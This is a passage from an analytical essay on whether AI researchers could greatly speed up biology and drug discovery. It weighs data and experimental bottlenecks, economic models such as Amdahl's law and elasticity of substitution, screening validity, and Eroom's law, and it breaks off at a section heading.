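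Other variables are known but hard to measure. A biopsy shows a few cells from a tumour at one moment, and Transformer adds that researchers cannot watch those cells evolve because measuring a cell's contents kills it. Most methods still kill the cell, but McCarty describes an exception called Live-seq, in which a researcher draws as little as a trillionth of a litre of fluid from a living cell and reads the RNA in it, so the same cell can be measured again later. Data from living people are even harder to collect, because doctors can take blood only so often and people do not take random drugs to provide training data for a model. Some measurements, such as lifespan, are slow by definition. Kimmel points out that a company trying to extend primate lifespans cannot collect lifespan data on large numbers of primates.

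Intelligence can sometimes fill a gap in the data by inference. *The new era of predictive biology* (Kimmel, 2026), by the same researcher who stresses observation, describes a field built on the idea that biological measurements share a great deal of information, so that gene activity might predict a cell's shape. Where this holds, a cheap measurement can replace an expensive one, once someone has checked the two against each other. In patients, the relation between the two measurements is often unclear, a problem that a column in the Timmerman Report calls the "epistemic opacity of biology".

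### More combinations than experiments

Most common diseases involve many genes, and a drug may need to act on several of them. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. The atlas used 7.7 million nuclei for 1,947 genes, or roughly 4,000 per gene. Those genes form about 1.9 million possible pairs (1,947 × 1,946 ÷ 2). The table shows what testing all pairs and triples would require at the same depth.

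| Genes switched off together | Combinations | Cells needed | Mice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,947 | 7.7 million | 74 |
| Two | 1.9 million | 7.5 billion | 72,000 |
| Three | 1.2 billion | 4.9 trillion | 47 million |

These totals are probably too low. Only half of the nuclei carried exactly one perturbation, so the typical gene had about 1,800 usable nuclei. The guides also edited their targets only 46.5% of the time on average in a test on 15 genes in cultured cells. If that rate held in the brain and the edits were independent, both edits would succeed in only about 22% of the cells that received two guides.

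Results also may not carry over from one cell type to another. The effects of switching off the gene *Mef2c* in neurons matched earlier results from mice lacking the gene fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7, but had almost no correlation with results from microglia, the brain's immune cells. And the atlas covers less than a tenth of the genome. Kimmel estimates that testing all pairs of genes in a single simple cell line would take about 100 million experiments, and that testing every possible stretch of DNA 100 letters long would take about 10<sup>60</sup>.

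Better technology will make some of this possible. Markov Bio found that the number of cells per study in one large project, the Human Cell Atlas, was growing tenfold in a little under three years. At that rate, an experiment nearly 1,000 times the size of the mouse atlas would be possible in about nine years. It would take longer to become affordable, because sequencing prices were halving roughly every two years. At that pace, sequencing for all pairs would cost in about 20 years what sequencing for single genes costs now.

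A good designer would not test all the pairs, though. Two genes interact if switching off both has an effect that researchers would not expect from switching off each one alone. Most pairs probably do not interact, so testing them would reveal very little. Shi and colleagues found that many perturbations affected few genes and that related perturbations often had similar effects. For example, perturbing any of six genes from two systems that maintain proteins altered the same 174 genes. If the 1,947 genes fell into 50 groups with similar effects, and one gene could represent each group, there would be only 1,225 pairs to test. That would take about 4.9 million cells, fewer than the atlas already has.

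It is hard to know which genes can stand for others. *Grin2a* and *Grin2b* looked like stand-ins for each other but turned out to have partly opposite effects. Single-gene tests can also miss the most important pairs. McCarty describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the gene *Akt1* in mice. About 40% of the animals died as newborns, while the rest seemed normal. He attributes such survival to related proteins filling in. If two genes back each other up, removing either one may seem harmless, while removing both may be deadly. A designer could look for backups among genes with similar sequences, but some backups may not resemble each other. The atlas therefore cannot show how few pairs would be enough.

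Researchers have found good answers among vast numbers of possibilities before. In directed evolution, which won Frances Arnold a Nobel Prize in 2018, they mutate a protein, keep the best versions and repeat. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* explains that this works when small steps can lead to the goal and researchers have a way to select for it. Kimmel proposes testing thousands of random DNA sequences, training a model on the results and using it to search the rest. So a huge number of combinations is not a strong objection by itself, but it becomes one when each test is slow, because directed evolution needs many rounds and Kimmel's approach needs many examples.

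### Outcomes that nobody could predict

Chaotic systems cannot be predicted far ahead, even when scientists know the rules and measure almost perfectly, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting point extends the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram describes a different obstacle, which he calls computational irreducibility. Some processes have no shortcut, so predicting the result takes about as much computation as the process itself. This would hold for any AI as much as for a person. But Wolfram also thinks that every such system contains pockets where shortcuts exist, and that these pockets make science possible.

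Extra intelligence cannot remove either limit, but they may not often constrain medicine. Nobody can predict which cell in a tumour will mutate next, but a doctor would not need to know if a treatment killed cells with any of the likely mutations. Similarly, a model could predict that 40% of mice lacking *Akt1* will die but not which ones, and such odds are enough for many decisions.

It is also hard to show that an outcome is unpredictable in principle. The mice that died may have been unlucky, or they may have differed from the survivors in some way that nobody measured. Better measurement would help only in the second case, and researchers usually cannot tell in advance which case they are in.

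### A radio and a microprocessor

Nintil cites two well-known papers as evidence that living systems are hard to understand. Both papers are about machines, and both attribute much of the difficulty to researchers' methods.

Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, a field that was publishing about 10,000 papers a year and seemed to understand its subject less and less. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what stopped the music. This would find a burnt-out part, but it probably wouldn't repair a radio whose parts were all intact and badly tuned. Lazebnik points out that living cells are full of tunable parts.

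He argues that an engineer could repair the radio because engineers share a precise, quantitative language for circuits, while biologists draw arrows between proteins. He rejects the argument that cells are too complex for engineering methods. In his view, a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, and things look more complex to people who understand them less. He adds that without formal tools, understanding a system with so many parts "requires geniuses", who are rare. His diagnosis fits Amodei's forecast well, since AI might supply both the formal tools and the geniuses.

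Two points count against that reading. Lazebnik admits in a figure caption that his own radio was still broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram, and biologists never had an equivalent diagram. They have also tried his remedy since, but according to Kimmel, the equations of systems biology have "failed to scale beyond the simplest interactions".

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. Jonas and Kording could record all 3,510 transistors at once while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

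First they removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that some games happened to need. A careless researcher might wrongly conclude that one of these transistors was specific to *Donkey Kong*. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none had a direct role in setting it. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It found some real connections, but in one game it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the chip's other small memory stores.

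Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists' current methods may fail to explain the brain "regardless of the amount of data". They had complete data on the microprocessor they studied, which counts against the view that missing data are the whole difficulty and suggests that better thinking could help. But the experiment was narrow. They watched the chip do only three things, and they suggest that simpler programs, written to exercise one function at a time, might have revealed more. They also warn against generalizing from a chip with one type of transistor to a brain with hundreds of types of neuron.

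The simulation itself supports the other side. A group of enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced every connection. Because they also knew how a transistor behaves, they could simulate the whole chip well enough to run the games. With complete measurements, they could predict the chip's behavior accurately without any of the methods that Jonas and Kording tested. Nobody has a comparable wiring diagram for a human brain, or as exact a description of its parts.

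Medicine may not need the kind of understanding the chip study sought. Feala notes in *The closed-loop manifesto* that most medicines were found to help patients long before anyone knew why. Albergotti (2026) argues in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* that biologists are learning, as AI experts did earlier, that their own knowledge can get in the way of more powerful computers. Nintil also favours aiming for control and letting models find the patterns, but warns that this is much harder for drugs than for self-driving cars. Car makers can collect large amounts of driving data and build realistic simulators, while drug developers can neither experiment freely on people nor simulate them.

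### Better experiments and better instruments

Amodei's main reply is that his "virtual biologist" would invent new tools, and that the great tools of biology "cut through intrinsic complexity and data limitations".

The atlas is a good example. In 2020, Jin, Simmons and colleagues used an earlier form of the technique to study 35 genes in the developing mouse brain (*In vivo Perturb-Seq reveals neuronal and glial abnormalities*). Less than six years later, the atlas covered 1,947. Xin Jin worked on both, and Feng Zhang, who had helped bring CRISPR to human cells, was a co-author of the first. The increase depended on inventions such as a way to hold the guide's RNA in the nucleus, where researchers could find it, and a system of barcodes for processing up to a million nuclei together. *Spatial CRISPR maps gene effects in the brain* (Palmgren, 2026) describes another advance, a version that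 leaves the tissue in place. Because of this, researchers can see how switching off a gene in one cell affects the cells around it, which the atlas could not show.

The choice of experiment can matter more than the number of experiments. In an analysis quoted by Nintil, Jack Scannell and colleagues compare early and later searches for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers got better results by testing a few hundred compounds in living animals than companies did in the late 1990s and early 2000s by testing about 10 million compounds against isolated targets. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the early researchers may have made the easiest discoveries.

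Transformer anticipates this reply. It accepts that a superhuman AI could identify the experiments worth running, but doesn't accept that the AI could simulate a disease whose course nobody has fully recorded in a living body. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works on machine learning for drug development, describes a similar problem to the scientists who reported a backlog of untested hypotheses. He says in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* that the field is rarely short of interesting ideas and that testing each one is enormously expensive.

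Both sides accept that biologists need observations, but they disagree about how many a very good researcher would need, which an experiment could measure. AI researchers could study the single-gene results from the atlas and name the 1,000 pairs of genes most likely to interact. A laboratory would then test those and 1,000 pairs chosen at random. At the atlas's depth this would take about 8 million cells, roughly as many as the atlas itself. Suppose ten of the random pairs interacted. Good judgement would be replacing a great many experiments if several hundred of the AI researchers' pairs also interacted, but hardly any if only about ten did. The random pairs would also give a first estimate of how many interactions the AI researchers had missed.

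A second test would need no laboratory. Jonas and Kording suggest using chips to check whether methods for studying the brain work. AI systems could try to explain a simulated chip whose design they had never seen, and they could measure and alter any part of it. Missing data could not explain a failure. If they succeeded with the chip but kept failing with cells, missing measurements would be a more likely explanation, though cells are also far more complicated.

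## Models of what happens when only the number of researchers grows

Economists and drug researchers have formulas for what happens when one input to a process grows and the others stay the same, and four of them apply to biology. Depending on the formula and the numbers used, a hundredfold increase in thinking might speed biology up by less than 50% or by a factor of thirty. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about a few quantities in biology, so the formulas are more useful for identifying the source of disagreement than for forecasting.

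### Faster thinking in a process that also has to wait

Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of the time between a project's start and its end, and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster. Everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a machine will run if they improve one component. If thinking takes 30% of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, it shrinks to 0.3% of the original total. The project then takes 70.3% as long as before, so it goes 1.42 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only 1.43 times as fast.

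The 30% figure is an illustration, but it is probably close for a drug. In Sertkaya and Berger's averages, non-clinical work takes about 27% of the time, though that work includes some waiting and the later stages include some thinking. The share of time spent thinking varies widely between projects, and may be nearly all of it for a geneticist who analyses existing data and very little for one who studies ageing in mice. Making thinking 100 times faster would speed up a project tenfold only if thinking took up about 91% of the time.

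Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but more researchers can also run more projects at once. If a thousand ten-year drug programmes started together and had enough laboratories and patients, they would produce nothing before year ten, when they would all finish. At Sertkaya and Berger's success rates, about 85 of them would end in an approved drug, slightly more than the 79 new drugs that companies launched worldwide in 2025. Their phase III trials would need roughly 160,000 volunteers. If another thousand programmes started every year, the number of new drugs a year worldwide would eventually more than double.

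So parallel work could greatly raise output without shortening the wait for the first result. That wait matters in a forecast that covers only 5 to 10 years. Even with the gain of 1.42, programmes that began on the first day would finish in year seven, and researchers could not use what they learned from those trials until then.

### Duplicated effort

Economists who study long-run growth often describe research with an "idea production function":

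new ideas per year = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *R* is the amount of research effort, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 1 no effort is lost to duplication, so twice the researchers produce twice the ideas. At λ = 0.5, ten times the researchers produce only 3.2 times the ideas. The exponent φ (phi) is negative if each idea makes the next one harder to find and positive if it makes the next one easier to find.

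Estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) lists earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which models AI and economic growth, assumes that λ is 1.

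| λ | Basis | Ideas from 10 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 1.6 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 0.85 | Highest value listed by Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1 times | 15 times |
| 1 | Assumption in Jones and Tonetti | 10 times | 10 times |

The exponent is too uncertain to support a forecast, partly because of measurement problems. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains that economists usually measure research input in dollars or full-time researchers and output in patents or productivity. Neither patents nor productivity is close to what a patient would call progress. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from a US policy group, notes that the usual models tie growth to the number of researchers even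 though countries have already added a great many.

The exponent φ matters less for Amodei's forecast than one might expect. If ideas get harder to find, they do so for AI researchers and people alike, at the same point in the sequence of discoveries. When research effort is constant in both cases, the time needed to get from one stock of ideas to a larger one is inversely proportional to *R*<sup>λ</sup>, and φ cancels out of the comparison. Ten times the researchers would therefore do fifty years of work in five years at λ = 1, in about 16 years at λ = 0.5 and in about 32 years at λ = 0.2. The comparison favors AI, because it leaves out that the number of human researchers might have grown during those fifty years.

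Values of λ for human researchers may not apply to AI researchers. AI researchers could share every result immediately, which would reduce duplication, but copies of one model may also tend to try the same things. *AgentRxiv* (2025) offers a little evidence from machine learning, where three AI "laboratories" working in parallel wrote 40 papers each. They reached higher accuracy sooner than a single laboratory did, but they cost $280 instead of $92, and some of the work was redundant because a laboratory could start on an idea before seeing that another was testing it.

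Making researchers faster also has a different effect from adding more of them. A researcher who thinks ten times faster can read the result of one analysis before starting the next, while ten researchers working in parallel may all make the same mistake. Amodei's AI researchers would be both numerous and fast, but λ measures only the diminishing returns from adding researchers.

A bigger problem is that *R* often stands for all research spending. When a country doubles that spending, it gets more laboratories and equipment as well as more scientists. An exponent estimated this way is therefore weak evidence about what happens when only the number of researchers grows.

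### Thinking and experiments as separate inputs

The usual way to separate the two is a constant-elasticity function. Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of experimental work, both equal to 1 today and equally important:

output = (½ × *T*<sup>*r*</sup> + ½ × *E*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that makes the best use of its budget will use about σ% more thinking per experiment. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. Economists call the scarce input a "weak link". When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of experiments. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *T* × *E*.

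| σ | Output if thinking rises 100-fold | Output if experiments also rise 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 18 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 24 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 27 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 43 times |

When σ is below 1, there is also a ceiling on the gain from more thinking. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times at σ = 0.5, about 5 times at 0.7 and 16 times at 0.8. At σ = 0.5 the function becomes Amdahl's law, with the weight on thinking in place of *p*, so setting that weight to 30% instead of 50% gives the same gain of 1.42 as before.

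*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) gives the closest estimate for research in general. Using US data for 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the output, it finds an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and research labour. If the two inputs have equal weights, a hundredfold rise in thinking would multiply output by about 4 to 5. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk conclude that the equipment needed to find ideas has become scarce, and they offer this as an alternative to the view that ideas themselves are harder to find. But patents cover everything from drugs to car parts, and equipment is not quite the same as experiments.

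Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the tasks that make up the whole economy. They rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a pooled estimate of 0.3 and newer ones between 0.4 and 0.7, and argue that these are upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks. In their model, making a third of the economy infinitely productive, roughly the part people do by thinking at a computer, would raise total output by less than 20%. If the elasticity were 0.5, the gain would be 50%.

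AI companies are a useful comparison because they also need both ideas and experiments, and their experiments use computing power, which has a market price. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to examine how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. With raw computing power as the measure, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so thinking and computing could easily replace each other. But researchers may need to test ideas on models near the size of the company's largest, and those tests take more computing power as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

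Whitfill and Wu's data were rough. Lacking better figures, they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Even so, the gap between their two results is relevant to biology, where it is just as unclear what to count as an experiment. Reading the genes of one cell gets cheaper every few years, but the price of a trial testing whether a drug helps people with Alzheimer's has not fallen in the same way. If the trial is the experiment that matters, many cheap cell measurements may not replace it.

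### How much of the work AI can take over

Amodei asked economists to think about the marginal returns to intelligence. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, took up the question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). His model treats research as many tasks that people or machines can do, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them as well as it can. AI can improve by getting better at the tasks machines already do or by taking over tasks from people.

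Jones starts from the fact that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, making all of that third infinitely productive would make progress 2.25 times as fast. This estimate is too generous, since the third includes buildings, materials and microscopes. If AI accounts for half of the third, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

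These gains are larger than Amdahl's law gives. Under that formula, speeding up a third of the work without limit yields only a 1.5-fold gain. Jones gets 1.5 times 1.5 because the laboratory also spends its savings on the remaining tasks. A biologist could use that money to hire technicians or buy another sequencing machine, but it would not make a mouse age faster, so slow experiments would not get the full second factor of 1.5.

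Taking over human tasks has a much bigger effect. If AI took over a quarter of human researchers' current tasks and was infinitely productive at them, progress could be at most 4 times faster. If it took over 90%, the limit would be 225 times. The tenfold speed-up that Amodei forecasts becomes possible only once AI takes over about half of the human tasks. If it took over 60%, AI would also have to become about 100 times more productive at what it does to reach that speed-up, but at 80% it would need to become only about 10 times more productive. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not bring a tenfold acceleration if more than half of human research tasks have to happen outside a computer.

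He expects the answer to differ by field, with enormous gains in pure mathematics and perhaps modest ones in drug development. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, similarly contrasts software, which AI can design and test thousands of times without physical experiments, with drugs, which require physical testing.

Amodei could reply that his AI researchers would run laboratory equipment, and so could take over far more than half of the tasks. This would count in full in Jones's model, because the model includes the cost of each task but not how long it takes. A robot can take over a technician's job of feeding cells overnight, but the cells grow no faster. The figure of 225 is therefore best read as progress per dollar, since the wait for results could remain much the same.

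Jones takes his elasticity from a 2019 study of research teams that he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. Across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, they found that tasks were complements in every field, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. However, they compared people on different teams and did not observe what happens when a machine becomes a million times better at one task. For an example of that, Jones points to his computer, which can invert a large matrix in a minute. Doing it by hand would take him a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

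He also warns of a second set of bottlenecks outside the laboratory. People depend on many organs, and the failure of any one can kill them. A cure for most cancers would still leave heart disease, dementia and diabetes, so how much longer people live would depend heavily on progress in the slowest field of medicine.

### Screening more candidates with an imperfect test

The fourth model describes how drug companies choose which compounds to develop. They test large numbers of compounds and develop the ones that score best, but the test is only a stand-in for what happens in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016) built the model in *When Quality Beats Quantity* to explain why drug research had become less productive while screening became much cheaper. They define predictive validity as the correlation, ρ (rho), between a candidate's score on the test and its score on a later, more definitive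 measure, such as the outcome in patients.

If both scores follow bell curves, a candidate that scores *y* standard deviations above average on the test will on average turn out to be only ρ × *y* above average in patients. For the best scorer among *N* candidates, this means

expected true value = ρ × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the highest value one would expect in *N* random draws from a bell curve. It rises slowly, because extreme values are so rare. For 1,000 candidates it is 3.24, and for 100,000 it is 4.38.

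If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with candidates' true quality, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates will on average be 1.30 standard deviations better than a typical one. Testing 100,000 candidates raises this to 1.75, as does testing the original 1,000 with a test whose correlation is 0.54.

Scannell and Bosley measured success differently, by the share of chosen candidates that turn out to be good, and reached a similar conclusion. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, testing more candidates hardly helped. They also modelled four tests in a row, each with a pass mark that only the top tenth of the original candidates could reach. If every test had a correlation of 0.9, a company would screen 22 candidates for each good one it found. At 0.3, it would screen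 about 739, and about half of its final choices would still be failures.

The formula helps explain why the old searches that Nintil describes, which tested antibacterials in animals, could beat much larger searches against isolated targets. The best of 300 compounds tested in animals would match the best of 10 million tested against a target if the animal test had a little under twice the validity. A difference that large is plausible for infections, because researchers can watch them clear up in a living animal.

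AI researchers could easily multiply *N*, since they can propose molecules without limit and score them on a computer. By this arithmetic, that would be one of the least valuable things they could do, and improving the candidates they start with would help more. If the average candidate were half a standard deviation better and nothing else changed, the best one would improve by 0.5 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.45 gained by screening a hundred times as many.

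One result in the paper is that adding a second test can make the final choice worse if the second test agrees closely with the first but only weakly with the outcome in patients. Adding an AI model's judgement to an existing test might have this effect if the model had learned mainly from cell experiments. The model would seem accurate because its predictions would keep matching the results in cells.

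These numbers also depend on the assumption that candidates' quality follows a bell curve. If a few candidates are far better than a bell curve allows, as penicillin perhaps was, then looking at more of them helps more than these numbers suggest. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. The values of ρ are even more uncertain. They write that companies never directly measure most of these correlations, and that many people in the industry would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to notice or impossible to know. The 0.40 and 0.54 above are examples, not the measured validity of any real test.

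### If AI also improves the experiments

All of these calculations hold something fixed that Amodei expects AI to change. The calculation using Amdahl's law holds the waiting time fixed. If, as before, thinking takes 30% of a project and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes 1.4 times as fast. If AI researchers also found a way to run the experiments twice as fast, the project would become 2.8 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require experiments about seven times as fast, and at that point further improvements in thinking would make almost no difference.

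The constant-elasticity function is even more sensitive to growth in experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in thinking only doubles output if experiments stay constant, but raises it 18-fold if experiments also grow tenfold. The choice of elasticity also matters much less when experiments grow. The results in the table then range from 13 to 43, compared with 1.3 to 30 when only thinking grows. People who accept the same economics will therefore still disagree about the forecast if they disagree about whether AI can improve experiments.

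A researcher who picks more informative experiments learns more from the same equipment, so "ten times the experiments" need not require ten times as many laboratories. Whitfill and Wu give this as the main reason why thinking might replace experiments. In the mouse-brain atlas, for example, if the genes fell into 50 groups whose members behaved alike, researchers with good judgement could skip more than 99.9% of the experiments on pairs of genes. If the genes don't group this way, researchers might be able to skip very few.

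When an experiment is slow because its outcome takes a long time to appear, AI researchers would need a faster measurement that predicts the outcome. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, that measurement would be another test with its own predictive validity.

### Parameters from a world without AI

The estimates of λ and σ come from economies in which people did nearly all the research. The amount of thinking in those economies never grew a hundredfold while laboratories stayed the same, so the estimates are based on much smaller changes. An elasticity of 0.7 might not hold for such a large increase.

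Jones and Tonetti give a reason to think the elasticity of substitution might rise. Their value of 0.3 applies while the division of work between people and machines stays fixed. Once firms can give machines more tasks, capital replaces labour more easily than this value implies. Something similar could happen in biology. Over a few months, a laboratory with many AI researchers would still need its usual experiments, but over ten years those researchers might invent ways to do without some of them.

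Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, and the results depend heavily on which past rate of machine improvement they project forward. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than the model allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider dispute to disagreement over whether weak links are a serious constraint.

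Benjamin Jones answers that the past contains extreme cases too. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight almost without limit, and each time other tasks became the bottleneck. He cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks while people's share of the work stayed high. New tools can also create new work for people.

This is good evidence about tools that do one thing, but weaker evidence about AI researchers, who could move on to whatever had become the bottleneck. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates weak links with the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI researcher could make both decisions. In biology, the remaining weak link would be the experiment, where the comparison with microscopes fits much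 better.

History also gives some support to the idea that automating more tasks matters more than improving the machines already in use. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about when each task became automated. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, the evidence that machines improved much faster than people almost disappears.

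The objection is strong against λ and σ, which are statistical estimates. It is much weaker against Amdahl's law, because *p* is a share of calendar time that anyone can record, and a cell's growth rate does not depend on who is doing the research. It is also weaker against the screening formula, which is arithmetic once the distributions are given. AI would change the formula's result by changing the candidates or the test.

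Benjamin Jones suggests measuring the elasticity directly, by varying the inputs to research tasks in an experiment and comparing the results. In biology, several laboratories could work on similar problems with equal budgets for experiments, but some would have ten times as much AI researcher time as the others. With equal weights on researcher time and experiments, the laboratories with more researcher time would confirm about 1.8 times as many findings at an elasticity of 0.5, and 4.3 times as many at an elasticity of 2. A third group with extra experiments but no extra researcher time would show whether equal weights are right.

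## What happened when human research effort was multiplied

Since the 1950s, rich countries have multiplied the number of researchers and their funding many times over, which is a slow version of what Amodei proposes. Medicine has not sped up in proportion, and economists and drug researchers disagree about why. If the remaining problems are harder, they will be harder for AI too. But if the added researchers were less able than the earlier ones, copies of a good AI model might do better than the historical record suggests.

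### More effort for each advance

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Doubling the density of a computer chip, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

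They found a similar pattern in medicine. They compared the number of drugs the FDA approved each year with the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing the industry's research spending by wages. The effective number of researchers rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per researcher fell to an eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007 and then recovered to about a fifth.

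"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates how many years of life were saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. It divides this by the number of research papers on the disease, or by the number of papers reporting clinical trials.

| Output | Period | Yearly change in output per unit of research spending | Yearly change in output per paper | Yearly change in output per trial report |
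|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | no figure | no figure |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | no figure | −0.6% | −5.7% |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | no figure | −6.1% | −10.1% |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | no figure | −3.7% | −7.2% |

The result for cancer depends heavily on how research is counted. In 1985, each trial report corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 the figure was just over one. But when Bloom and colleagues counted all papers, productivity hardly changed over three decades. The decline was not steady either, because productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Trial reports also represent different amounts of work, so if journals published more small trials, output per trial would fall even if research had not become harder.

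These figures are averages, while Amodei's forecast concerns what additional researchers would achieve. If effort rose ninefold and productivity fell to a fifth of its earlier level, approvals rose only about 1.8 times. But nobody knows how many drugs the 1970 workforce would have found in 2014. If the drugs that were easy to find had run out, it might have found very few, and the extra researchers would deserve credit for most of the drugs approved that year.

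### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about a hundredfold over 60 years. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the regular doubling of chip density.

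Over the same period, many steps in drug research became far cheaper. Chemists learned to make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules per person per year, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a compound against a protein fell tenfold. This is awkward for anyone who expects faster thinking or cheaper screening to be enough. Amodei could fairly answer that these were narrow tools, and that none of them chose the next experiment. Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

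- New drugs have to improve on old ones. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a songwriter would struggle if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them.
- Regulators became more cautious. Each safety scandal led to stricter rules, which regulators rarely relaxed afterwards.
- Companies tended to add people and money to their projects, partly in order to reach the market first, without getting much more for it.
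- Companies put too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening. They moved from testing compounds in animals to testing them against isolated targets, while their understanding of disease was still incomplete.

In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell wrote that the most important cause is arguably the growing stock of cheap generic drugs. When a drug loses its patent, it becomes much cheaper but works as well as it did. A company with a good new idea for treating high blood pressure then has little reason to develop it, even if such ideas are no harder to find than before. Eroom's law somewhat understates medical progress, because patients still benefit from the old drugs.

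The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA approved 21 new drugs that year and 59 in 2018, and the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that output per researcher more than doubled between 2007 and 2014. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues attributed much of the recovery to better information about which drug targets matter, including evidence from human genetics. They also credited a shift towards rare diseases and a more flexible regulator. If companies did get better at choosing targets, AI might help them improve further. But Citeline found that trial success rates fell in the decade to 2023, which would be surprising if companies had become much better at choosing. Drugs for rare diseases and cancers can often win approval after smaller trials, so part of the recovery may have come from companies shifting to those diseases.

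### What extra public money bought

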